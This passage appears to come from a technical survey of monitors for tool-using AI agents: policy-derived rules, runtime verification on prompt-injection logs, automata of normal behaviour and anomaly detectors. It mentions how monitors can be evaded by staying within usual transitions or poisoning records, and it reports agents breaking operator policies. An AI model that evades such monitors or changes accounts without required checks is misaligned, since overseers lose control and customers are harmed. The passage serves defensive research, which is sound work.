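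World2Rules also describes a fixed situation, with no representation of time. Both invented rules depend on order, since a backup helps only if it comes before the deletion. An analyst could supply facts such as "step 3 came before step 6", but the ILP program would then have many more combinations to search.

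## Drawing rules from written policies and language models

A rule learner can find only the rules that its labelled runs support, and ten unsafe runs support very few. But operators often know some rules before anything goes wrong. In the invented coding data, the agent's instructions limited its changes to /work/app, so the operator could have turned that limit into a check without any labelled runs. When a run fails in a new way, a person or a language model can read the run and state the mistake as a general rule.

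### From a written policy to a check

To test a policy sentence, someone has to split it into a guard, which determines when the rule applies, and an assertion, which must then be true. For example, "get explicit confirmation before a financial step" has the guard "the next call moves money" and the assertion "the customer has agreed to this payment". A program can check the guard from the tool's name, but the assertion is harder to check because customers agree in many ways.

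*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) lists four systems that apply such rules to agents. AgentSpec gives developers a small language for writing rules, and Progent restricts which tool calls an agent can make. GuardAgent uses a second agent to turn a policy into code that checks the first agent, and ShieldAgent turns policy documents into a network of rules with probabilities. Developers have mostly tested these systems against attacks, which may look quite different from accidental failures.

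AgentPex, built by Sharma and colleagues, uses the language model GPT-5 mini to extract rules and then score each run against them. The model reads the agent's instructions and tool descriptions and lists only the rules they state, not those they imply. The airline instructions in τ²-bench gave 68 rules about what the agent writes and 36 about the order of its actions.

Reviewers spot-checked 13 reported violations and found no errors, but with so small a sample, up to about 21% of all reports could still be wrong. Nine of ten extracted rules fully matched the instructions. The tenth lacked a condition, so it could flag permitted behaviour.

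Sharma and colleagues ran AgentPex on 424 runs. Its score for the rules about what the agent writes predicted task failure with an AUROC of only 0.680. AgentPex also found violations in 48 of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs that had earned full marks. The most common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid. Claude did this in 128 of its 140 runs (91%), so a rule that flags it is useless as an alarm, even though it matches the policy exactly.

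In seven instances, o4-mini committed a rarer but more serious violation by changing an account without first checking the customer's identity. These seven would be easy to miss in a raw count that included hundreds of formatting errors, so someone has to rank the rules by how much harm breaking them could do. The instructions often don't help with this ranking. Sharma and colleagues point out that developers lack a clear way to separate binding commands from advice.

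AgentPex needs about nine model calls and 139 seconds per run, which is too slow for a check after every step. But once its rules are written down, ordinary code can check many of them, such as whether an identity lookup came before an account change. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar approach, where a model proposes rules once per domain for spotting suspicious tool outputs, and code then applies them to every run.

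### Constraints written for a single run

Some mistakes break no general policy. In one shop run, the agent looked up a product and told the customer there were 11 T-shirt options. AgentRx, the system described in *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), wrote a constraint for that run that recounted the options in the tool's result and compared the total with the agent's number. A similar constraint could have caught the false departure time in the flight run from the first section.

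AgentRx generates some constraints from the tool descriptions and policy, and others from the run so far. Code checks the simpler ones and a language model checks the rest. The method is meant to find the decisive step, where a failed run became unrecoverable. Barke and colleagues tested it on 115 failed runs, each of which took people 20 to 24 minutes to annotate. They then asked a GPT-5 judge to identify the decisive step, with and without a list of violated constraints.

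| Failed runs | Correct step, judge alone | Correct step, best version with violations |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench shop tasks (29) | 32.2% | 54.0% |
| Flash, which diagnoses software incidents (42) | 80.9% | 81.8% |
| Magentic-One, web and file tasks (44) | 31.8% | 27.3% |
| Magentic-One, runs of up to 50 steps (27) | 42.0% | 46.9% |

Only the shop tasks show a large gain, from about 9 correct runs to 16, and the table lists the best of several versions. That version also generated its constraints with access to the whole run. When AgentRx had only the prefix, as a live monitor would, its best result on the shop tasks was 41.4%.

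Every run in the test had failed, so the results give no false-alarm rate. Barke and colleagues sampled 115 shop runs to get their 29 failures, and applying the constraints to the other 86 would be an easy way to estimate that rate.

### One candidate rule per failure

*RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to compare each failed run with a correct run of the same task and write an if-then rule that would have prevented the mistake. In one task, the agent had to identify the maternal grandfather of Viacheslav I of Kiev. It asked for him directly, and the tool found no data. Under the resulting rule, the agent should break such questions into steps, in this case finding the mother first and then her father.

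Each candidate rule had to improve the agent's result on the original task when added to the agent's prompt. This produced 72 rules on ToolHop, a benchmark of multi-step questions, and 151 on BFCL. Many overlapped, so Gao and colleagues reduced the collection using minimum description length.

This criterion treats a rule set as a way to shorten a message. Suppose a colleague has the logs of the 1,000 runs in the invented coding data, and we want to send them the labels. We can send some rules, followed by a list of the runs the rules get wrong. The best rule set is the one that makes the whole message shortest. Specifying which k of n runs are exceptions takes log₂ C(n, k) bits, ignoring the few bits needed to state k and n.

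| Invented rule set | Exceptions to list | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 10 unsafe runs among 1,000 | 77.8 |
| Backup rule | 2 normal runs among 7 flagged, 5 unsafe among 993 unflagged | 47.2 |
| Backup OR credential | 5 normal runs among 12 flagged, 3 unsafe among 988 unflagged | 36.9 |

Adding the credential rule saves about 10 bits. That makes it worth including if it was picked from 100 candidates, since communicating the choice takes 6.6 bits, but not if it was picked from 5,000, which takes 12.3 bits. This matches the earlier Bayesian calculation for the same rule. RIPPER uses the same principle to determine when to stop adding rules.

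Gao and colleagues use a different version, which minimises

α × (total length of the rules) − [k log₂(k/n) + (n − k) log₂(1 − k/n)],

where n is the number of failures, k is the number that the rules correct, and α sets the cost of a longer rule. With ten failures, the second part costs 4.7 bits if the rules correct nine and 8.8 bits if they correct seven. A rule that corrects two failures no other rule can fix therefore stays unless its own length costs more than 4.1 bits.

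Gao and colleagues acknowledge that an empty rule set gets the best possible score under this formula, because correcting no failures also takes zero bits. In practice, their search does not reach the empty set, because it starts with rules that already correct many failures and removes or broadens one at a time. But if the starting rules correct fewer than half of the failures, removing a useful rule shortens both parts of the message. The starting rules could easily correct fewer than half when every failure is different.

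Trimming cut the two collections to 67 and 121 rules. On new ToolHop tasks, the success rate of the small model Llama 3.2 rose from 26.5% without rules to 27.6% with the full set and 31.1% with the trimmed set. On another part of BFCL, 90 training tasks produced four rules, which raised success from 55.2% to 62.1%. If the agent did about as well on the training tasks as on the test tasks, roughly 40 of those 90 runs failed, so even this small experiment had many more failures to learn from than an operator with ten unsafe runs would.

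### Why advice to an agent is not yet an alarm

RIMRULE puts its rules in the agent's prompt as instructions. To turn the grandfather rule into an alarm, someone has to reverse its second half, so that it fires when a question involves a family relationship and the agent does not break the question into steps. But some agents answer such questions correctly in one step. The experiments show that following the advice helps, which doesn't mean that ignoring it predicts failure.

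Overly broad rules also do less damage as advice than as alarms. An irrelevant tip uses prompt space and may distract the agent, but a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time each time it fires. The formula above counts only failures, so it doesn't penalize a rule that would apply to every normal run. Reusing these rules as alarms requires adding that penalty, as the labels example does by listing false alarms among the exceptions.

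Giving agents a rule as advice can still be better than using it to flag failures, since preventing a failure is better than detecting it. But agents don't always comply, as the 128 Claude runs show, so operators should put important rules in the prompt and also check the logs for violations.

### Sorting failures into types

A language model can also read many runs and build a codebook, a list of recurring behaviours with definitions and examples. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, automate grounded theory, a method social scientists use to analyse interviews. In their system, AutoTraceGT, a model tags parts of each run with short descriptions and supporting quotations. It then groups the tags from 30 runs into categories and merges these into the codebook. The process stops when new categories make up less than 20% of the changes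 to the codebook in two consecutive rounds.

Lu and colleagues compared the results with failure types that experts had drawn up for three benchmarks.

| Failed runs | Expert types covered | Codebook categories with an expert match | Runs whose expert explanation was covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks (100) | 75.0% | 60.0% | 82.4% |
| GAIA, research questions (50) | 73.7% | 63.2% | 58.0% |
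| WebShop, online shopping (50) | 90.9% | 88.9% | 87.9% |

A single pass by the same model covered only 54.5% to 63.6% of the expert types. Two reviewers judged all 17 unmatched categories to be real behaviours and agreed that 14 were related to failure. In one category, the agent announces a new plan but carries on as before.

The codebook was less impressive at predicting failure from the first half of a run. With GPT-5-mini, its AUROC was 0.624 on τ-bench, 0.751 on web browsing and 0.770 on SWE-agent. A simpler codebook, which a model wrote from a few examples, scored 0.663, 0.749 and 0.724. Combining the two gave the highest AUROC on all three. However, failures made up 40% to 92% of these runs, so the test shows little about rare failures.

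Rare failures are also a problem for the stopping rule. One τ-bench codebook was complete after three batches, or 90 runs. An operator who drew 90 runs at random from the invented coding data would have a 39% chance of getting no unsafe runs. It would be safer to include every known unsafe run and keep going after the categories settle. With GPT-5-mini, tagging costs less than one cent per run, so the operator could afford to tag all 1,000.

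A model has to decide whether each category is present in a run, so the categories are not rules, but some suggest conditions that code can test. For example, in the web tasks, clicking a visible button was associated with success, while clicking and then finishing without verification was associated with failure. A rule could flag any run in which the agent declares the task complete without having read anything since its last change.

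### Five hand-written rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote five general rules and measured how often they fired on existing logs. The rules cover deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or devices. They all have the same form, for example:

destructive(a) AND NOT previously approved(a).

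Kekatos and colleagues wrote the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events, and used an existing monitoring program to check logs against them. The logs came from three sources. In AgentDojo, attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. In STAC, tool calls that look harmless add up to a harmful result. R-Judge is a collection of safe and unsafe records.

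| Logs | Bad runs flagged | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | no normal runs |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The precision calculated from the AgentDojo figures is 58% if unsuccessful attacks count as normal runs. But successful attacks made up 28% of those runs. If only 1% of runs were unsafe, the same recall and a false-alarm rate of 29.3% would give a precision of about 2.4%. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs to review, not for blocking actions.

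False alarms were common mainly because the logs contained almost no approvals. An AgentDojo user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything, and only 6 of the 483 STAC runs recorded an approval. So the condition "not previously approved" was nearly always true, and the rules flagged runs based on the type of action alone. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, where moving money is part of the job, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of normal runs.

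The same rules might work better on τ-bench, where 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain a customer's approval before the agent makes a change, but τ-bench has no attack labels to test this with. All three attack collections also lack real times and the state of the system before and after each action. Kekatos and colleagues recommend logging twelve fields for every event: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval number, session number, state before, state after, and how far the data's source can be trusted.

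Rules that used more of the available history did better. One flagged a payment only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's earlier records. Compared with flagging every unapproved transfer, this reduced false alarms on banking tasks from 44.0% to 24.0%, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. That comparison included only 25 normal banking runs, but across all models the change removed 75 false alarms from 700 runs. An attacker who can influence the records such a rule reads may be able to avoid detection, so the rule should accept only data from lookups the agent made itself.

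### Checking a proposed rule before use

A rule written before seeing any labels needs less statistical support than one found by searching, because it needs no correction for thousands of candidates. But if a model wrote the rule after reading an unsafe run, that run can't count as evidence. If the rule matches one of the other nine unsafe runs in the invented coding data and no normal ones, the p-value is 9/999, or about 0.009. That is significant for a single proposal but not for the best of 30.

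If ten runs each fail in a different way, a good rule may match only one of them. Some systems would discard that rule. For example, the method in *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) drops any group of fewer than three similar failures. For rare harm, it seems better to keep a rule based on one failure if there is a convincing reason for the rule and it rarely flags normal runs.

Plausible rules can easily be too narrow or too broad. In *AIR* (2026), GPT-5 wrote safety rules for several kinds of agent, including household robots. One rule was about putting a metal fork in a microwave, so it would miss other dangerous objects. Another was that a microwave may cause a fire, which could apply to any microwave use.

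An operator should first check that a rule can fire at all. In the AgentDojo test, the rule about switching off protections never fired because the agents had no tools for doing so, so the result gave no evidence about the rule's quality. The operator should count how often a rule's guard applies, then insert a violation into a normal run and confirm that the rule fires. *ToolGuardian* (2026) also recommends testing rules on scenarios that someone else has written.

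This kind of test can also reveal coding mistakes. Kekatos and colleagues at first detected approvals by searching tool names for strings such as "ack", which also appears in "Slack". Fixing this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%.

Next, the operator should test the rule on normal runs from real agents doing ordinary work, using only runs that played no part in writing the rule. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a rule requiring tools to run in a fixed order. The rule caught all 50 planted errors of one kind and raised no alarms on clean runs, but it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that had passed the task checker. Agents can evidently reach a correct result while running tools in a different order.

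The number of normal runs needed depends on the base rate. For a base rate π, recall R and a target precision P, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is

F = πR(1 − P) ÷ (P(1 − π)).

If 1% of runs are unsafe and the rule catches half of them, it needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% or less to reach 50% precision. When a rule raises no alarms on n normal runs, its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3/n, so the operator needs about 600 normal runs to check that the rule meets this limit. If only 1 run in 1,000 is unsafe, the operator needs about 6,000.

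If the rule fires, someone should read the runs it flagged. Some may be unsafe runs that were not labeled. Others may break a policy that the agent breaks all the time, in which case the operator should fix the prompt or drop the alarm. Removing each condition in turn also helps, because it shows whether that condition affects the alarms. On AgentDojo, removing "not previously approved" would have changed none of the alarms, which would have shown that the rules were only detecting types of action.

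*AutoSpec* (2026) describes a way to repair rules using the safe runs they wrongly flag and the unsafe runs they miss. A rule cannot be tested fairly on the runs used to repair it, so each revision needs fresh normal runs.

The final rules also need to be tested as a set. Twenty rules that each flag a different 0.5% of normal runs would together flag 10% of them. If 1% of all runs were unsafe, precision would be only about 9%, even if the rules caught every unsafe run.

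## Modelling normal behaviour when failures are too few

Rule learners and policy checks use normal runs mainly to count false alarms, so 990 of the 1,000 runs in the invented coding data are used for little else. An operator can instead learn what normal runs look like and flag any run that departs from that pattern. This requires no unsafe examples, so it could catch a kind of failure that nobody has seen before.

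Some methods train only on runs confirmed as normal or successful, which is called one-class learning. Others train on all the logs and assume that bad runs are too few to matter. Cho and colleagues build their automata from logs of both successful and failed runs, without using the labels.

### Building an automaton by hand

These six normal runs are invented, and their events record only the tool's name.

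| Run | Events in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | test, edit, test |
| 2 | test, edit, test |
| 3 | test, list, edit, test |
| 4 | test, list, delete, test |
| 5 | test, list, edit, edit, test |
| 6 | test, list, delete, test |

The method first builds a prefix tree, which has one state for every different beginning of a run. All six runs start with a test, so the tree starts with a single branch, which then splits into "edit" and "list". The tree has 11 states, including the start, and accepts only sequences that match the beginning of one of the six runs.

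The next step merges all states that the same event leads to. The tree's three "edit" states, which follow different histories, become one. Five states remain: the start and one for each event type. The result is a directly-follows automaton, because its arrows show which event came directly after which.

| From | To, with number of times seen |
|---|---|
| start | test 6 |
| test | list 4, edit 2 |
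| edit | test 4, edit 1 |
| list | edit 2, delete 2 |
| delete | test 2 |

Finally, the method drops any arrow seen only once, unless it is the only way out of its state. Here it drops the arrow from "edit" to itself.

Merging makes the map more permissive. It now accepts "test, list, delete, test, edit, test" because each adjacent pair of events occurs somewhere in the six runs, although no run contains the whole sequence. Dropping the rare arrow makes the map stricter. It now rejects any run in which the agent edits two files in a row, although the agent did this harmlessly in run 5.

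On the twelve public data sets, Cho and colleagues obtained automata with 7 to 43 states, each built in about a tenth of a second or less. RPNI is an older learning algorithm that needs negative examples to merge states safely. On the SWE-agent runs, its automaton still had 59,510 states when the algorithm reached its time limit, which is too many for anyone to read.

They also estimate how many runs the map needs. If the true map has r arrows, and each appears in at least a share p of runs, then

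N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ)

independent runs are enough to see every arrow with probability 1 − δ. For the 51 arrows of the SWE-agent map, with p = 1% and δ = 5%, this gives 693 runs. But if some legitimate steps occur in only 1 run in 1,000, the number rises to about 6,900. An operator with 990 normal runs should therefore expect to see harmless steps that the map lacks.

Training on unlabelled runs creates the opposite problem. If two of the ten unsafe runs in the invented data share a dangerous transition, that transition appears twice, so the method keeps it in the map. A later run can then make the same transition and still fit the map.

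### The surprise of one run

Replaying a run shows only whether each step has an arrow. Surprise also measures how unlikely the step was. Let C(q, a) be the number of times event a followed state q in the training runs, and let |A| be the number of event types. The estimated probability of the event is

P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + 1) ÷ (total count of events after q + |A|),

and its surprise is −log₂ P(a | q), measured in bits. Adding one to each count keeps unseen events from having zero probability.

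The invented unsafe run with the full disk, coded by tool name, was "test, list, delete, delete, list, delete, test". Its scores, based on the six runs above, are as follows.

| Step | Transition | Times seen | Probability | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start → test | 6 of 6 | 7/10 | 0.51 |
| 2 | test → list | 4 of 6 | 5/10 | 1.00 |
| 3 | list → delete | 2 of 4 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| 4 | delete → delete | 0 of 2 | 1/6 | 2.58 |
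| 5 | delete → list | 0 of 2 | 1/6 | 2.58 |
| 6 | list → delete | 2 of 4 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| 7 | delete → test | 2 of 2 | 3/6 | 1.00 |

The unsafe run averages 1.50 bits per step, compared with 0.98 for run 4, so it does stand out. But the deletion outside the agent's folder at step 6 scores no higher than the permitted attempt at step 3. The highest scores go to the harmless retry at step 4 and the folder listing at step 5. The listing is a real warning sign because the agent looked outside its folder, but the automaton would have given the same score to a listing of the agent's own folder. The run's normal twin has the same seven events, so it has the same average.

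Recording the place in each event would distinguish the two, but someone would first have to know that the place matters, and then they could write the policy check directly.

The automaton also has a very short memory, since each state represents only the last event. After a payment, for example, its predictions are the same whether or not the customer had agreed to it three steps earlier. Counting adjacent pairs of events therefore gives the same predictions. Cho and colleagues confirmed this on all twelve data sets, where the two methods agreed to within 0.0009 bits. Basing the surprise features on the last two events instead of one lowered the average AUROC for predicting failure by 0.021. Gill and colleagues likewise found that longer sequences rarely help when runs are limited.

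### Which results depend on labels

On its own, a run's fit to the map predicts failure no better than chance. This isn't surprising, because on every data set new runs replayed almost completely (at least 99.7% of steps on average). Failed runs mostly use the same transitions as successful ones.

Replay is better at detecting logs that don't belong than at noticing a missing step. Cho and colleagues could perfectly separate an agent's own runs from those of a different data set. When they replaced one event in a run with another, the automaton rejected 77% to 100% of the altered runs, depending on the data set. When they removed one event instead, it rejected only 61% of the altered runs on the telephone-company tasks of τ²-bench. This is a serious weakness because skipped steps accounted for most failed checks in *MANTRA*.

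The high AUROCs depend on labels. For each state, the trained classifier receives the number of visits, message lengths, error rate and some timing information. It also receives five summaries of surprise, including the average and maximum. On new runs, its AUROC ranged from 0.703 on SWE-smith to 0.941 on the telephone-company tasks. The table separates results that used labels from those that didn't.

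| Score | Used labels? | SWE-agent AUROC | SWE-smith AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined anomaly score | described as unsupervised | 0.747 | 0.653 |
| Event counts, pairs and sequence statistics | yes | 0.793 | 0.703 |
| Per-state features, simple classifier | yes | 0.813 | 0.718 |
| Per-state and surprise features, stronger classifier | yes | 0.799 | 0.703 |

The automaton's features improve a classifier that already uses event counts and sequence statistics by only about two percentage points. The version with surprise features and a stronger classifier did no better than the simple one on these two data sets.

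The combined anomaly score adds up rejected steps, unusual visits to states, an unusual ending, extra loops and unusual length. It comes fairly close to the classifiers. The ten SWE-agent runs with the highest scores had all failed, but 84.3% of all SWE-agent runs fail, so ten runs picked at random would all be failures about 18% of the time. On SWE-smith, where about a quarter of runs fail, only two of the top ten had failed, which is no better than random picking.

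The score also relies on extra loops being a bad sign. This is true of the coding agents, where failed SWE-agent runs averaged 54.8 loops and successful ones 25.3. But on WebArena, successful runs had more loops than failed ones (9.9 against 6.4). Without labels, an operator can't tell whether extra loops suggest failure or success for a new agent.

On ATBench's safety labels, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.894. A simpler classifier that also had labels but used only event counts reached 0.553. Adding features that compare how safe and unsafe runs leave each state raised the AUROC of a similar baseline to 0.703. The rest of the gain probably comes from message lengths, error rates and the stronger classifier. Cho and colleagues report the combined anomaly score only for the two coding data sets, so the ATBench result is not evidence that normal runs alone are enough to find unsafe ones.

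One suggestion is that 16 to 160 labelled runs could be enough to train a failure predictor. That may be true where success and failure are both common, but if 1% of runs are unsafe, 160 randomly chosen runs would contain fewer than two unsafe ones on average.

The two-condition monitor from the first section flags runs that keep returning to the same few states. Its F1 on SWE-agent was 0.904, against 0.914 for flagging every run. On the airline tasks, its F1 was 0.776, slightly above the roughly 0.75 for flagging every run. On the retail tasks, the runs it flagged were slightly less likely than average to have failed. A version with a much stricter threshold raised no false alarms on SWE-agent and caught 11.3% of failures, but the test set had only about 63 successful runs, so the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5%.

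### Changing the language model

An operator may replace the model behind an agent but keep the same tools. Cho and colleagues tested the effect of such a change on τ²-bench with four models, training the failure predictor on one model's runs and applying it to another's.

| Tasks | AUROC, same model | AUROC, different model | Steps of another model's runs that replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.926 | 0.773 | 96.2% |
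| Retail | 0.749 | 0.681 | 97.2% |
| Telephone company | 0.956 | 0.905 | 99.0% |
| Average | 0.877 | 0.786 | 97.5% |

The features carry over fairly well between models on average, but the worst pair scored only 0.54. Cho and colleagues also found that a single automaton built from all four models' runs could replay every model's runs in full. This is weaker evidence of shared behaviour than the last column, because runs from each model were used to build the automaton.

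If every new transition triggers an alarm, a change of model will probably cause many false alarms. The operator should collect normal runs from the new model and rebuild the map from them before relying on it.

### Checking both the order and the content of calls

A map of adjacent pairs works poorly when steps can happen in any order. The clinic agent that Liu and colleagues used to test TraceAegis can consult 18 medical departments, which gives 306 ordered pairs. If no earlier patient went from psychiatry to orthopaedics, that pair looks new even though nothing is wrong with it.

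TraceAegis learns from normal runs which tools must follow others and which can be called in any order, and it arranges the tools in levels. For the clinic, looking up symptom keywords is on the first level, matching them to departments is on the second, and all the departments are on the third. It splits a run that visits two departments into two short sequences, each with the lookup, the matching step and one department. A new combination of departments therefore resembles normal runs, but a department call before the lookup is still unfamiliar.

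A language model then describes the content of each short sequence. For example, if one patient with knee pain and another with arm pain both went to orthopaedics, it might combine these cases into one rule. TraceAegis first checks the order of the calls in a new run. If the order is familiar, a language model checks whether the content fits the rule.

Liu and colleagues tested this on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests. For each agent, 150 abnormal runs had an unfamiliar order of steps caused by malicious instructions or tool responses. Another 150 had a familiar order but the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. These are the results with DeepSeek-V3.

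| Agent | Unfamiliar order caught | Familiar order, wrong content caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 141 of 150 | 148 of 150 | 96.7% |
| Purchasing | 150 of 150 | 130 of 150 | 93.0% |

DeepSeek-V3 alone caught only 84 of the 150 purchasing runs with wrong content, so the learned rules helped. But the result depends on the model, since TraceAegis caught only 64 of them with the smaller Gemma-3-27B.

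The published figures imply that the tests had equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs, with false-alarm rates of about 3.3% for the clinic agent and 7% for the purchasing agent. If only 1% of runs were abnormal, precision would fall to about 23% and 12%, respectively. Both agents follow fixed workflows, which makes their normal behaviour unusually easy to learn. A coding agent that chooses its own steps would be harder to model.

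TraceAegis also depends on its training runs being normal. It never discards an ordering it has learned, and it treats the order of two tools as interchangeable if both orders appear in the training runs. If one bad run with two steps reversed got into the training data, TraceAegis could learn that their order doesn't matter.

### Using the text of each step

Some detectors avoid a fixed list of events by turning the text of each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The simplest approach averages the embeddings of all steps in a run and looks for averages far from normal. But one strange step moves the average by only a tenth of its own distance from normal in a run of ten steps, and by a fiftieth in a run of 50.

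*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested three standard anomaly detectors on such averages and reported F1 scores of 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69. The test had 836 bad runs and 1,000 good ones, so flagging every run would have scored about 0.63, better than two of the three detectors.

Trajectory Guard reads the steps in order instead. From 5,752 good runs, it learns to place each run close to its own task and far from other tasks, which helps it recognise a plan that doesn't fit the request. At the same time, it learns to compress a run and reconstruct its steps, which should work less well for an unfamiliar sequence. The combination reached an F1 of 0.92, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. In a separate comparison, Advani found that matching runs to tasks scored 0.82 on its own and reconstruction scored 0.75.

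However, GPT-5 created the bad runs in that test by inserting one to three wrong steps into good runs. In one example, an agent changing a family's phone plans also searches for new apps to download, which is odd but hardly dangerous. Advani also used GPT-5's anomalies to choose the alarm threshold, so the detector did need examples of bad runs.

On outside data, Trajectory Guard caught 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failed runs from Who&When, a collection of failures by teams of agents. Neither test had any normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have caught 100%. The detector may also have reacted to unfamiliar log formats, not just to failures. It did worse on long runs, with F1 falling from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of more than ten. The network has to compress every run into 128 numbers, so even a valid long run is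 hard to reconstruct.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower problem. Its method, OAT, looks for the steps that caused the failure in a run already known to have failed. It trains on about 100 successful runs, with no failures and no labels on individual steps.

OAT represents each step by the internal activity of a language model that processes it. A small network then learns how these representations usually move from one step to the next in successful runs. The anomaly score of step t is

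e_t = ‖h_t − ĥ_t‖²,

the squared distance between the actual representation h_t and the one the network reconstructs, ĥ_t. Yeh and colleagues tested OAT on 88 failed runs from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use.

| Method | F1 for finding bad steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One random step per run | 0.255 | 0.529 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.181 | 0.515 |
| Isolation forest | 0.411 | 0.589 |
| OAT | 0.435 | 0.629 |

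OAT and isolation forest, an older anomaly detector that scores each step separately, both did much better than GPT-5. Modelling how a run moves from step to step therefore seems to add only a little. On Who&When, OAT reached a higher AUROC of 0.758 after Yeh and colleagues adjusted the new representations to resemble those from training.

OAT isn't suitable as an alarm in this form. Its threshold is set to flag about 20% of steps in successful runs. If those flags were independent, 89% of normal ten-step runs would contain at least one. The scores are also hard to interpret. *ReCast* (2026), which uses OAT's released code as a baseline, reduces 5,120 numbers per step to 64, none of which has a name.

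### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

Suppose that, after a failed deletion, an agent stops and asks the user for permission to clear another folder. If no earlier agent had asked, this could be the most surprising step in the log, even though it is the safest thing the agent could do. In the SWE-agent data, 82% of runs have a unique sequence of events, so uniqueness is almost useless for telling whether a run went wrong.

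A model of normal behaviour can also miss bad behaviour that is common. If trained on the 140 Claude runs from the AgentPex test, nearly all of which broke the same messaging rule, it would treat the violation as normal and could flag the 12 runs in which the agent followed the rule. It can miss more serious violations for the same reason. Cho and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who knows the usual transitions can stay within them.

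If good and bad runs really did follow two such automata, the best possible test would compare how likely a run is under each of them. A detector trained only on normal runs can estimate only how likely the run is if it is good. The figures below are invented.

| Invented event | Probability in normal runs | Probability in unsafe runs | Surprise under the normal model | Unsafe ÷ normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
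| Agent renames a log file | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.0 bits | 1 |
| Agent retries a refused action | 20% | 80% | 2.3 bits | 4 |

The renamed file is far more surprising than the retry but gives no evidence of danger. The retry is fairly ordinary, yet it quadruples the odds that the run is unsafe. Surprise would rank the two events correctly only if dangerous agents tended to do things that normal agents rarely do. This is plausible for some attacks, such as when an agent suddenly calls a tool it has never needed, but much less plausible when an agent makes a familiar kind of call with the wrong target.

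More normal runs can't solve this, because they only improve the estimate of what is normal. Someone still has to judge whether an unusual step is harmful, using a label, a written policy or their own knowledge of the work. Huang and colleagues use labels for this, giving each state in their automaton a risk of failure.

### Turning an anomaly into a rule

A reviewer can judge little from a total score of 1.50 bits, so it is more useful to name the transition that raised the score and show how often it has occurred. "After a deletion, the agent listed a folder; seen 0 times in 2" is weak evidence, because two deletions are too few to establish what usually follows. If the same transition had occurred 0 times in 2,000 deletions, it would be rare, and its surprise would be about 11 bits instead of 2.58.

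The reviewer then opens the run. In the invented unsafe run, step 4 is a retry of a failed command, which the reviewer can mark as harmless so that it no longer raises an alarm. At step 5, the agent listed /work after failing to delete something in its own folder. The reviewer might turn this into the listing rule from the earlier rule-learning example, "a deletion failed, and later the agent listed a folder outside /work/app". The automaton only pointed to the step, so the reviewer had to add the failure and the location to make the warning useful.

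This takes less work than it may seem, because one judgement applies to every run with the same transition. The SWE-agent data have 24 event types, so there are 576 possible transitions (ordered pairs of events), most of which will never occur. A reviewer can judge each new transition when it first appears. If a transition is harmless in some runs and dangerous in others, the reviewer should add a condition, as in the folder example, instead of approving or banning it outright.

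Rules can also flag steps that happen out of order. Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on a company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities. The agent normally retrieves and analyses code, checks it while it runs, and then writes a report. In a red-team attack, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write the report before checking the running code. TraceAegis detected the reversed order and caught 132 of the 140 altered sequences in the exercise (94.3%).

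A reviewer could express this as "the agent ran the check after writing the report". Writing "the agent wrote a report without running the check" would be a mistake, because the check is optional for this agent and many normal runs may omit it. Probably only someone who knows the workflow would notice the difference.

An analyst can also look for steps that must occur in a certain order before any run has failed. Suppose the identity check comes before the change in all of 300 normal runs that change a customer's account. Exceptions then probably make up less than 1% of such runs, and "account change with no earlier identity check" is a reasonable candidate for a rule. This method also covers skipped steps, which a map of adjacent pairs can miss.

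Trajectory Guard and OAT leave the reviewer with more work. Trajectory Guard gives a score for the whole run. OAT can identify a suspicious step but not the feature that made it suspicious, so the reviewer must work this out from the text.

The new rule needs the same check on fresh normal runs as a rule taken from a policy. But if no labelled unsafe run supports the rule, its recall is unknown, and the reviewer keeps it because they judge the behaviour dangerous. The reviewer should record that reason beside the rule so that others can challenge it.

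## Predicting failure from the first part of a run

A reviewer labels a run after reading all of it, but a monitor has to judge the run while it is still going. Many steps of a bad run may be harmless. In the invented coding run with the full disk, the agent began by running tests, listing a folder and trying a deletion it was allowed to make. A learner that predicts from prefixes, the first parts of runs, needs a label for each prefix, which the analyst has to derive from the single label on the whole run.

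One way is to choose a warning horizon H, the number of steps ahead that the monitor should predict. Huang and colleagues label the prefix ending at step t as

p_t = 1 if the run failed and T − t ≤ H, otherwise 0,

where T is the number of steps in the run. An infinite horizon gives every prefix the run's own label. The lead time is how much of the run remains when the first alarm goes off, here given as a share of its length.

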